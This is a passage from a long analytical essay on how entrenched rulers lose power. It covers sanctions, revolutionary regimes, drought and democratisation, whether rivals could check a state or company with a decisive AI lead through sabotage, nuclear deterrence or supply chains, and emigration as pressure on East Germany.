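Kaempfer and Lowenberg developed a general theory of this kind in *The Theory of International Economic Sanctions* (1988). They use public-choice economics, which treats policy as the result of competing pressure from interest groups. In their theory, a government pursues an objectionable policy because the policy's supporters spend more effort and money on it than its opponents spend resisting it, so sanctions change the policy only if they change that balance.

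In a hypothetical country, the supporters of a policy earn 100 in total and spend 10 per cent of it on political pressure, while the opponents earn 40 and spend 15 per cent, so the supporters outspend the opponents by 10 to 6. An embargo then costs the country 15. If the supporters lose 5 and the opponents lose 10, their spending falls to 9.5 and 4.5, and the supporters' lead grows from 4 to 5, which entrenches the policy. If the supporters bear the entire loss, their lead shrinks to 2.5, which weakens the policy.

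This is why Kaempfer and Lowenberg favour sanctions that fall on particular groups. They note that white South Africans spent three times as large a share of their income on cigarettes as black South Africans, so a ban on tobacco exports to the country would have hurt whites disproportionately. Sanctions can also make the policy itself more expensive to carry out by withholding something it needs, such as weapons parts.

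Sanctions have a second, less direct effect in the theory. People who dislike the policy learn that foreigners condemn it too, which suggests to them that the opposition may eventually win. People are more willing to join a movement that has a chance of winning, and each new member improves its chances. A boycott of sporting events can send this signal while doing almost no economic damage.

Broad sanctions may enrich the people they are supposed to hurt. When imports become scarce, their prices rise, and whoever can still bring them in makes a large profit. Kaempfer and Lowenberg report that leaders or their associates made such profits in Rhodesia, Haiti and Serbia. Wider international cooperation on sanctions can make this worse, because it shuts out legal traders in third countries and leaves more of the business to smugglers in the target country.

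These models assume that a government can drop the objectionable policy and stay in office. Kaempfer and Lowenberg, with William Mertens, later adapted the analysis to a ruler who stays in power by buying loyalty and paying for repression. In *International Economic Sanctions Against a Dictator* (2004), sanctions change the price of both, and the result depends partly on whether they make opposition groups more or less effective. Idrobo (2024) finds that sanctions on Venezuela disproportionately hurt the government's opponents, many of whom emigrated, and argues that their departure could leave the regime stronger than before.

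Freezing the assets of a ruler's closest associates avoids much of this harm to bystanders, but its effect still depends on the associates. In *Targeted Sanctions Against Authoritarian Elites*, Wong, Grauvogel and Marinov model a ruler who needs powerful subordinates to put down protests but fears that they will use their power against him. Sanctions make serving him less attractive. If he distrusts his subordinates, he takes power away from them, which reduces repression and gives protesters a better chance. If he thinks most of them are loyal, he may give them more power, which increases both repression and the risk of a coup. The paper illustrates the first response with Venezuela and the second with Eritrea. In the model, both responses leave the ruler less secure than he would be without sanctions.

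### Regimes that outside attack can strengthen

Some regimes have withstood nearly everything their enemies could do short of invasion. In *Revolution and Dictatorship*, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that the toughest autocracies are those that began in a violent social revolution. They define this as one in which a mass movement from outside the state overthrows the old regime, the army and police collapse, and the new rulers try to remake society by force. Only twenty autocracies since 1900 meet this definition, including those of Russia, China, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran.

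Their statistical evidence, first published in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* by Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020), covers all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. An estimated 71 per cent of revolutionary regimes lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 per cent of the others. In any given year, revolutionary regimes were about a fifth as likely as the others to break down. The association persists when the researchers control for economic development, growth, oil wealth and the type of regime.

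Levitsky and Way think foreign hostility helps produce this durability. Revolutionaries usually take over a ruined state and then provoke powerful enemies, for instance by seizing foreign companies or arming rebels next door. Seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. Regimes that survived these wars came out with leaders who regarded dissent as treason, armies and secret police commanded by fellow revolutionaries, and few independent organisations left to oppose them. The people who might have staged a coup were gone or had become loyal.

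Cuba followed this path. In 1961 its government defeated an invasion by exiles whom the United States had armed and trained, and it then faced an American embargo. The loss of Soviet support thirty years later caused an economic catastrophe, but nobody in the Communist Party leadership defected. Zambia had no such revolution. Economic crisis and protests there in 1991 led officials to desert the ruling party in large numbers, and it lost power that year.

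The sample of twenty regimes is small, and several of them shared an ideology and a patron. The cases also show that enough foreign force can defeat even a revolutionary regime. Of the eleven that had fallen by the time Levitsky and Way wrote, foreign troops helped to bring down at least three: the Hungarian Soviet Republic in 1919, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979 and the first Taliban government in Afghanistan in 2001. Embargoes and hostile neighbours gave these regimes' elites a reason to stay together, but an army that reached the capital could remove the regime even if they did.

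### Droughts and the window of opportunity

Sanctions and invasions are poor tests of whether outside events cause political change, because governments choose when to use them and may pick regimes that are already weak. Rainfall avoids this problem because governments don't control it. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) used rainfall to study sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2004, with 955 observations that each covered one country in one year. Many of these economies depended on farming, so a dry year made people poorer for a while.

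They measured democracy by the Polity score, which runs from −10 to +10 and reflects limits on the ruler, political competition and how openly a country chooses its leaders. They compared each country's dry years with its own wetter ones, allowing for long-term trends and for anything that affected the whole region in the same year. When rainfall was 10 per cent lower, income per person fell by about 0.8 per cent. The following year, the Polity score rose by an extra 0.15 points, and an autocracy's probability of becoming a democracy rose by 1.25 percentage points.

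The average yearly probability of such a transition was 3.6 per cent, so this is a sizeable relative increase. Even so, about 95 in 100 autocracies would remain autocracies after a year with 10 per cent less rain. Assuming that rain affects politics only through income, Brückner and Ciccone estimate that a temporary 1 per cent fall in income raises the chance of a transition by 1.3 percentage points.

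Their explanation comes from an earlier theory by Acemoglu and Robinson. People who strike or rebel lose income they could have earned, and in a bad year they have less to lose. Suppose overthrowing the ruler is worth 70 to each citizen and revolt costs a year's income. In a normal year income is 100, so nobody rebels. In a drought it drops to 60, so each citizen would gain 10 by rebelling. The ruler could offer each citizen 5 every year, which would add up to more than that gain by the third year. But the citizens know that when the rains return they will have no reason to rebel, so he will have no reason to pay. They can count on only the first 5, so they refuse.

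To avoid a revolt or having to suppress one, the ruler must offer something he cannot easily take back, such as a share in choosing the government. The drought therefore gives citizens a brief chance to obtain a lasting change. If income fell permanently instead, citizens could threaten revolt every year, and the ruler would have to keep paying them. The ruler who resigns and the citizens who accept a subsidy both depend on a promise from someone who may later have no reason to keep it.

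Several findings fit this account. Droughts preceded free elections in Madagascar and Mali in the early 1990s. In countries with relatively small farming sectors, rain had no statistically significant effect on either income or democracy, which suggests that dry weather did not help protesters more directly, such as by keeping roads passable.

The result is less secure than the main estimates make it look. When Brückner and Ciccone used the year-to-year change in rainfall, the effect was positive, negative or insignificant depending on the measure of democracy. They reply that their theory concerns rain that is low compared with what people expect in future, not compared with last year. Rainfall measured by ground stations alone also had no significant effect on income in these years, perhaps because the average number of stations per country had fallen from 40 in the 1960s to 8 after 2000.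 The method also removes whatever affected the whole region at once, so it cannot measure the general effect of the end of the Cold War, probably the largest outside shock of the period.

### Outsiders who work through insiders

A list of who removed each ruler can leave out whoever encouraged or armed the people who did it. Rafael Trujillo had dominated the Dominican Republic for three decades when Dominicans shot him in May 1961. Classified by immediate cause, his removal was an assassination, but American officials had supplied some of the conspirators with guns, and Kaempfer and Lowenberg cite research in which Jonathan Kirshner concludes that American sanctions gave the opposition vital support. When Trujillo's relatives tried to hold on to power that November, the United States sent warships to the coast and the family left.

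Less direct influence is harder to trace. Nikolay Marinov concluded in a 2005 study, quoted in *Playing to the Home Crowd*, that sanctions "destabilize the leaders they target", whatever else they fail to achieve. If he is right, some of Svolik's 205 coups had foreign causes. East Germany's citizens brought down their government in 1989, but only after the Soviet Union had stopped protecting it.

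Defenders of the insider view can answer that the same outside event destroys some regimes and spares others. When the Cold War ended, autocracies across the world lost foreign patrons and faced economic crises and pressure to hold elections. Levitsky and Way point out that every communist regime that survived into the twenty-first century had begun in a violent revolution. In sub-Saharan Africa, the only Soviet client regimes to survive were those of Angola and Mozambique, which had also begun in violent revolutions. The regimes that survived were the ones whose elites and armies held together.

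This reply is better at explaining which regimes fell than when they fell. Most of the regimes that collapsed around 1990 had survived for decades without a revolutionary elite until the outside shock came. Their weakness and the shock were probably both necessary, and if so, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. The insider view is still useful to governments deciding what to do, because they can impose an embargo much more easily than they can make another country's army disloyal.

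### Rulers whose enforcers are machines

If insiders usually decide whether a ruler falls, the loyal AI systems that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine would protect a ruler from the kind of removal that has ended most dictators' rule. In Svolik's terms, a ruler with such systems would become an established autocrat at once, without the years of small power grabs during which allies can still stop him.

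Pressure that works through insiders would also lose much of its force. A travel ban on the security chief achieves little when software does his job. Impoverishing the regime's supporters does not shift the political balance if the ruler no longer needs their support. His subjects would still have less to lose by revolting during a drought, but Acemoglu and Robinson's ruler makes concessions because repression is costly. If machines made repression cheap and reliable, he could wait out the drought without making concessions.

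In principle, AI might make it easier for rulers to step down. A system that could enforce a constitution could also enforce an amnesty, and a retiring ruler might trust it more than his successors or the government of Nigeria. But the same system could also enforce bargains between a dictator and his allies, and so remove the quarrels that have led to most coups.

The small share of dictators toppled by foreign intervention is therefore a poor guide to how much outsiders would matter under such a ruler. Outsiders have seldom had to act alone, because disloyal insiders usually acted first. Without those insiders, a foreign state strong enough to use force, or to threaten it credibly, might be the only remaining check on the ruler.

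## The view that an AI leader would still face rivals able to stop it

Several writers on security expect that foreign states strong enough to threaten an AI leader would survive. They think rivals would interfere before a lead became decisive, and doubt that even a huge lead would let one country conquer a nuclear-armed one. They add that intelligence alone does not win wars and that the leader would need chips and machines from abroad. A company that moved first would also have to deal with its own government.

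### Sabotage before a lead becomes decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state has a strong reason to disable a rival's project before it produces superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might use the AI to gain weapons that nobody could resist, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The lagging state could not hold the rival to a promise of peaceful use. It could disable the project by anything from covert interference to an open attack on a data centre. A leading state that foresees this has a reason not to try building superintelligence. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

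The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear states refrain from attacking because each could retaliate. But sabotage would stop the leader before it gained its advantage, rather than punish it afterwards. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) infer that sabotage could deter even if nobody found out who was responsible. The clearest trigger for sabotage they suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They also consider today's projects easy to disrupt, because the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, most companies guard their secrets poorly, and better protection would slow a project down.

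Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, trying costs 10, and rivals have an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. The expected value of trying is 20 minus 10, or 10, which is still better than giving up. The threat deters only if sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely to work or if some further punishment comes with it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined leader would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it and reveal its intentions. The objection also matters less here than for a theory of deterrence, because successful sabotage stops a leader even if the threat did not.

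Rivals would have to notice the project in time, however. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they would. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to observe. Senior American policymakers said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had developed for far less than American companies were spending. Analysts might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it was pursuing superintelligence, in which case sabotage would start a needless conflict. Closer spying is also risky, because an agent who can measure a project's progress can often steal its results.

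The threat might also cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Each side might expect the other to attack if it thought a breakthrough was near, and so attack first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the Cold War was stable because neither superpower could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the policy. He also doubts the threat is credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would be left. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce them. This is a fair defence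 of their proposals, but in making it they also concede that rivals might strike on poor information.

In April 2026, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller proposed an alternative called "AGI Rideout", under which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The aim would be to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology took, without trying to win the race or restrict it. Mazarr similarly recommends that countries disperse and protect their AI facilities and promise not to attack each other's.

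Lagging states would be harder to defeat if they followed this advice, and rivals would lose much of their ability to sabotage the leader's project if the leader followed it too. Resilience may therefore make war less likely while removing the earliest check on a first mover. The argument that rivals could stop it would then depend more on what they could do afterwards.

### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

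The political scientist James Fearon thinks rivals with nuclear weapons could do a great deal to stop an AI leader. He makes the case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Before 1945 a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the larger economy usually had the advantage. A nuclear state can destroy cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that an AI leader's economy and drones would not allow it to conquer a nuclear rival safely either.

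He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of catastrophe. A weak country can outbid a strong one if it cares more about what is at stake. A threatened government usually cares more about surviving than anyone else cares about removing it.

The formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes an equation for this kind of standoff. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of trying. Attacking pays only if victory is worth more than

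*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. If the strike has a 50 per cent chance of success, victory must be worth more than 1,020. At a 90 per cent chance the threshold drops to about 122, and at 99 per cent it drops to about 20. Deterrence can weaken long before a first strike is certain to work.

The equation serves there as a contrast with the race to AGI, in which, according to the paper, the loser cannot retaliate and so gains no safety by waiting. But this result depends on the assumption that whoever first obtains AGI, and keeps it aligned with their wishes, will dominate the other side in every domain. Fearon rejects that assumption, since a loser with submarines full of nuclear missiles could still retaliate.

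An AI leader could overcome this obstacle by destroying a rival's arsenal in one attack or by building a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely because thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, they would all work only about 37 per cent of the time. A planner could improve those odds by assigning several weapons to each target, but could not check the estimate with a real test. The rival could also add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, and deliver its weapons by other means. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

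The best criticism of this argument is that AI could make it affordable to disarm a nuclear rival. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that this has always been physically possible but too expensive. In his example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor. If AI did the design, testing and paperwork, the leader's interceptors might cost $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in space, as well as enough radar satellites and underwater drones to follow mobile launchers and submarines. More accurate missiles would also allow smaller warheads, which he thinks could reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the moral taboo against one.

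Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. In his example, however, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold. A tenfold fall would only make it as expensive as the missile it intercepts. Even tenfold is ambitious on his evidence. Research and administration account for about half of spending at one of the two rocket companies he examines and nearly 70 per cent at the other. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall roughly twofold at the first company and threefold at the second. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components. He does cite one component, a satellite instrument, that can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

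Defences that cost as much as the missiles they stop might still be enough for the leader, because they would face only the missiles that survived a first strike. If the cost ratio had reversed, a rival could still build more missiles in reply, but each would cost it more than the leader paid to neutralise it. Pimpale and Fearon therefore disagree mainly about whether a lagging state could adapt quickly and cheaply enough. Fearon assumes that countermeasures will remain affordable, while Pimpale thinks a large AI lead would change that.

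Even if Fearon is right, nuclear weapons would protect the leader as well as its rivals. The United States and China are the most likely to move first, and both have large nuclear arsenals. A foreign coalition therefore could not march into either capital to depose an entrenched ruler, as the Allies did in Berlin. Fearon observes that the United States, despite its vast superiority, has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons programme. Nuclear deterrence would thus preserve other states and prevent a world government by conquest, but it would do little to help them change the rules inside the leading country. It would also leave most states dependent on allies for protection, because only nine have nuclear weapons of their own.

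### Why a cleverer army might not win

Countries without nuclear weapons would have to rely on the ordinary difficulties of war. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, written for Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) argues that these difficulties would limit a first mover's gains. The first difficulty he discusses is unpredictability. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and a defender who can guard only one chooses by tossing a coin. Even an attacker of unlimited intelligence will meet the guard half the time if it cannot see the coin.

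Brilliant victories often involve risks of this kind. Germany defeated France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come, which was through the Ardennes. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the advancing army. Weisiger thinks an AGI might find the best gamble available to a commander, but that the gamble could still fail.

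Speed also has limits. In Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. Opponents look for ways to counter any weapon that works well, so an army that relied on AI would have to replace its machines constantly, and could do so only as fast as its factories produced new ones. Fearon makes the related point that good ideas take time to put into use, because somebody must build the factory, train the units and settle thousands of small disputes about design. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that the American military might have to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI.

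Winning battles might not be enough either. The United States quickly defeated the armies of Iraq and the Taliban but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger suspects that AI propaganda would make occupation harder, because people would resist a message more if they thought a foreign AI had written it.

Friction does not protect every country equally. The coin-toss defence fails if the attacker has enough forces to strike both places, or sensors good enough to detect which one is guarded. Weisiger accepts that AI would widen the gap between advanced armies and unprepared ones, which was already enormous when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Lessons from past occupations also don't carry over easily if machines do the occupying. American governments left Afghanistan partly because soldiers were dying and voters were losing patience. The cheap surveillance that Finnveden,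 Riedel and Shulman describe in *AGI and Lock-in* would reduce both the deaths and the impatience.

A more basic criticism is that friction mostly causes delay. If the leader needed five years to turn an invention into an army, neighbours who could copy the invention in three would have time to respond, but the delay would not save them if the leader's advantage kept growing in the meantime. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields years before others, so that nobody would gain an advantage in everything at once. Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated research could produce a sudden leap. Military history cannot settle this disagreement, because no past army had a weapon that could design its own successors.

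### Chips, machines and the countries that supply them

A first mover would also need computer chips, and no country makes the most advanced ones alone. The American company Nvidia designs many of the chips used to train AI, and TSMC manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC prints their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has sold commercially. ASML buys the machines' mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and makes a crucial part of their light source in California. Hendrycks and Khoja describe these supply chains as so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years.

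How far this would restrain a leader depends on which country is leading. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer, but under American pressure it declined to renew the licence in 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine. A Chinese first mover would therefore have to do without such machines or build its own. The United States is much less exposed to deliberate refusal. Taiwan relies on American support against a Chinese invasion, and ASML cannot easily do without its American operations. If the Dutch or Taiwanese government withheld equipment to restrain the United States, the United States could retaliate at once.

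China could disrupt Taiwan's chip plants by blockade or war, and Hendrycks and his co-authors treat the concentration of production there as a danger to the United States. But a disruption would cut off everyone who buys from Taiwan, including China's own companies. It would slow the leader's growth, but the leader could keep running its AI systems on the chips it had already installed. If those systems could already improve themselves by finding better algorithms, the lead might continue to widen.

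Countries can also rebuild a chokepoint elsewhere. TSMC began producing advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, although it had not yet produced working chips. Such projects take a long time. ASML needed nearly two decades to get from its own first prototype to large-scale commercial use. The lag Fearon describes between ideas and factories therefore gives suppliers some years of influence, though AI that was good at engineering might shorten them. That influence is greatest before anybody has a decisive lead, which is also when it is hardest to persuade a government to sacrifice exports to prevent a danger that may never come.

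### Companies and their own governments

The argument so far assumes that the first mover is a state. A company has no army or territory, and its staff, offices and bank accounts are within a government's reach. In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could use this power.

On June 2 the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to submit some advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so it withdrew the models from everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises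 an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. The models returned on July 1, as Lawfare reported that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

The government had a weak legal basis for this. Export control law deals with transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply that law to the mere use of a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog found that other parts of the export control rules fitted no better, partly because the Trump administration had rescinded a rule covering model weights in 2025. Anthropic nevertheless complied on the day it received the order. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed two weeks later that, under pressure from the administration,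 it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The Center for American Progress concluded that the review had in effect become licensing.

These events are good evidence that a leading AI company still answered to its own state in 2026. They are weaker evidence about a company with a decisive strategic advantage, because Anthropic had nothing like one. It depended on customers, courts and electricity, and it could expect to get its models back if it cooperated. A company whose AI could defend it against the police, or whose leaders had allies in the government, might respond differently. Nobody can test this safely, so a state that wanted to keep control would have to act before the company was strong enough to refuse.

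The company's obedience also shifts the problem to the government, which can probably take control of a model if it can withdraw one. The state would then become the first mover. The people most affected by the June order were foreigners, who lost access to two leading models on the instructions of an official they could not vote for or sue effectively. Washington checked Anthropic from outside, but it could use the same power to keep AI from other countries. Stratfor thinks such restrictions might instead slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, which would make them a poor way to hold a lead.

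### What would settle the dispute

Much depends on how much warning rivals would get. Let *t*₁ be the time they need to notice a bid for dominance, *t*₂ the time they need to agree on a response and carry it out, and *T* the time between the first detectable signs and a decisive lead. They can stop the leader beforehand only if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ < *T*.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave a chance to react. In Bostrom's fastest scenarios, it would take minutes, hours or days, and no government could respond. Rivals could improve their chances by shortening *t*₁. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon, suggests that governments track published test results and how much computing power developers use. She admits that a state that hides its progress could gain an advantage over one that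 does not. Evidence on growth and diffusion is needed to judge whether an intelligence explosion would occur and whether rivals could copy its results in time.

If rivals missed that opportunity, the most important question would be whether their nuclear arsenals could survive. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that AI could make one state unrivalled in its ability to coerce others if it undermined nuclear deterrence. Governments can partly watch for this in advance, unlike the speed of an intelligence explosion. Fearon's case would be much weaker if a navy learned to follow every enemy submarine continuously, or if an interceptor became cheaper than the missile it was meant to stop. Pimpale's case would be much weaker if submarines stayed hidden and decoys stayed cheap while AI improved rapidly.

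Governments may not wait for this evidence. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a race between the United States and China, participants asked to advise the American government disagreed about how much a first mover would gain. Their views shaped how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous. A leader that wrongly expected AGI to bring total victory might start a war, and rivals might miss their chance to intervene if they wrongly believed their arsenals would always protect them.

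## Does emigration force a ruler to change?

People can leave an entrenched ruler without waiting for a foreign government to act against him, as long as another country will let them in. It is less clear whether their leaving helps the people who stay. Some economists think that losing residents pushes governments to perform better. Others have warned that the first to leave are often those who would have fought hardest for change.

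### Competition for residents

The hopeful view usually starts from Tiebout's 1956 paper, *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*. Tiebout asked how a government could learn what its residents would pay for public services, since anyone who expects to be taxed for a park has a reason to understate how much they want it. He answered that people reveal this by choosing where to live. If many towns offer different combinations of taxes and services, parents who care about schools can move to a town with good schools and high taxes, and people who would rather keep their money can choose a town with lower taxes.

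Tiebout made seven assumptions, which suit American suburbs much better than they suit states.

| Tiebout's assumption about towns | Does it hold for states? |
|---|---|
| Residents move freely to the town they like best | No. Rulers may block departure, and other states may refuse entry |
| Residents know how the towns differ | Partly. Censors hide conditions abroad, but broadcasts and relatives' letters reveal some of them |
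| There are many towns to choose from | Barely. Fewer than 200 states exist, and most people could settle in only a few |
| Jobs do not limit the choice, because everyone lives on dividends | No. Most migrants need work, often in a new language |
| One town's services neither help nor harm another town | No. Wars, pollution and epidemics cross borders |
| Each town has a best size, at which services cost least per resident | Doubtful. Few governments could say what theirs is |
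| Towns below their best size try to attract residents | Not always. A ruler may prefer fewer and more obedient subjects |

A suburb cannot stop families from leaving and must then spread its costs over fewer taxpayers, whereas a state can guard its border, and its ruler may be glad to see some people go. Tiebout's basic model treats each town's taxes and services as more or less fixed, so people get what they want by moving to a town that suits them, and no town has to change its policy. Competition changes policy only where governments want more residents, as some European kings did when they took in skilled minorities whom their neighbours had persecuted.

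### How leaving can silence protest

Albert Hirschman, an economist who had left Berlin in 1933 after Hitler came to power, approached the subject through Nigeria's state railway. It was losing long-distance freight to lorries, but its service did not improve. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman gave two reasons. The government covered the railway's losses, so losing customers put little pressure on its managers. The customers who switched to lorries were also the ones who cared most about good service and would have complained loudest if they had had no alternative.

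Exit can therefore punish a declining organisation while weakening voice within it. Hirschman thought that a firm recovers most easily when it has both alert and sluggish customers, because the alert ones warn it by leaving and the sluggish ones keep it in business while it improves. Loyalty can also help by persuading discontented members to stay and complain for a while before leaving. But he noticed that rulers could use exit to their advantage. Latin American governments had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, which he called a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

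### When a ruler gains by opening the border

Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, turned Hirschman's argument into a game between a ruler and a population of identical citizens. They disagree about a policy *x*, from 0 to 1, which gives the citizens *x* and the ruler 1 − *x*. If the citizens leave, they get *e* and the ruler gets *r*. Because *e* + *r* is less than 1, there is always some policy that both sides prefer to an exodus.

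The citizens first decide whether to organise, which costs them *w*. If they do not, the ruler offers them exactly what they would get by leaving, so *x* = *e*. If they do, the two sides bargain and split the gain from avoiding an exodus equally, which gives

*x* = (1 + *e* − *r*) / 2.

Organising is worth the cost when

*w* < (1 − *e* − *r*) / 2.

Suppose *e* and *r* are both 0.2 and organising costs 0.25. Unorganised citizens would get 0.2. Organised citizens get a policy of 0.5, which is worth 0.25 after the cost, so they organise. Then a neighbouring country relaxes its entry rules and *e* rises to 0.4. Citizens would now get 0.4 without organising and 0.35 (0.6 minus 0.25) if they organised, so they stop organising. They are better off, but so is the ruler, whose share rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

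An open border does not help every ruler in this way. If organising had cost 0.5, the citizens would have kept quiet in both situations, and the easier escape would only have reduced the ruler's share from 0.8 to 0.6. A ruler who has silenced his subjects therefore has a strong reason to close the border, whereas one who faces an organised opposition may do better to open it. Gehlbach shows more generally that rulers always gain from making protest harder but only sometimes from making departure harder, because trapped citizens are easier to exploit but more likely to organise.

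The outcome also depends on how badly an exodus would hurt the ruler. If *e* stays at 0.4 but *r* falls from 0.2 to zero, the citizens organise again and obtain a policy of 0.7, because they have more to gain from bargaining when losing them would do the ruler serious harm.

Nobody leaves in this model, because the ruler always concedes just enough to keep everyone at home. The number of emigrants is therefore a poor measure of how much influence people gain from being able to leave. But this result depends on everyone being identical and fully informed. Real citizens differ, so a ruler can let the troublesome ones go and keep the rest. They are also unsure how discontented their neighbours are and how far the ruler would go to stop them, and this uncertainty mattered a great deal in East Germany.

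### East Germany behind the Wall

By its own count, East Germany lost about 250,000 people a year to West Germany in the first years after it was founded in 1949. Many were young and well educated. The government made emigration illegal in 1952 and closed its border with West Germany, but people could still cross from East Berlin to West Berlin.

The exodus did lead to a concession. In June 1953 the Soviet leadership, worried partly by the number of people leaving, told the East German government to slow its drive towards socialism. The government eased its pressure on farmers and shopkeepers but at first kept an increase in workers' production quotas. Strikes and protests spread across the country on 17 June, and Soviet troops used tanks to suppress them.

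People kept leaving East Germany, and by the summer of 1961 at least three million had moved west since the end of the war. Losses of this kind should force a government to compete for residents, but on the night of 12 August the East German government began to seal off West Berlin instead, first with barbed wire and then with a wall. Departures fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 a year, and at least 140 people died at the Berlin Wall over the next 28 years.

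Opposition in East Germany stayed quiet for a long time afterwards, although there were large protests in Czechoslovakia and Poland. Gehlbach, following Hirschman, attributes this to both exit and voice. West Germany remained an unusually attractive destination, even if few could reach it. Protest was also especially dangerous in a state on the front line of the Cold War, and East Germans had no equivalent of the Polish Catholic Church to shelter dissidents. The government also got rid of some of its critics. In 1976 it stripped the singer Wolf Biermann of his citizenship while he was on tour in the West, and from the 1960s West Germany paid it to release more than 30,000 political prisoners, most of whom moved west.

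In 1983 the East German government tried this on a larger scale, though not entirely by choice. It was close to bankruptcy, and West Germany made easier travel and emigration a condition of two loans of about a billion marks each. The Soviet Union, which wanted progress in its own negotiations with the West, also pressed East Germany to accept an international agreement on family reunification. That September the government allowed citizens with relatives abroad to apply to leave. First-time applications rose from about 10,000 a year to 57,600 in 1984. Over two years, about 65,000 more people left than would have left at the earlier rate.

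Officials hoped to satisfy the demand for emigration permanently and to get rid of criminals and opponents. To test whether this worked, Hans Lueders compared places that lost many people with places that lost few. *Emigration Policy Under Authoritarianism and Incentives to Break the Law*, a summary of his findings from CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University, reports that ordinary crime mostly fell where many people had left. Attempts to cross the border illegally also fell in these places at first, but by 1987 both these attempts and petitions about exit visas had begun to rise steeply there.

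The evidence that troublemakers had gone is weaker than the evidence that more people wanted to follow them. Ordinary crime fell, but no fall shows up per resident, so it may only reflect a smaller population. Border offences rose even per resident, and the national total went from about 5,000 a year before the reform to more than 13,000 afterwards. Emigrants gave their friends and relatives a contact in the West and showed them how to get out. Applicants who defied the authorities also had a better chance of getting a visa. An internal government report estimated that each approved departure produced one or two new applicants.

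### The exodus and the marches of 1989

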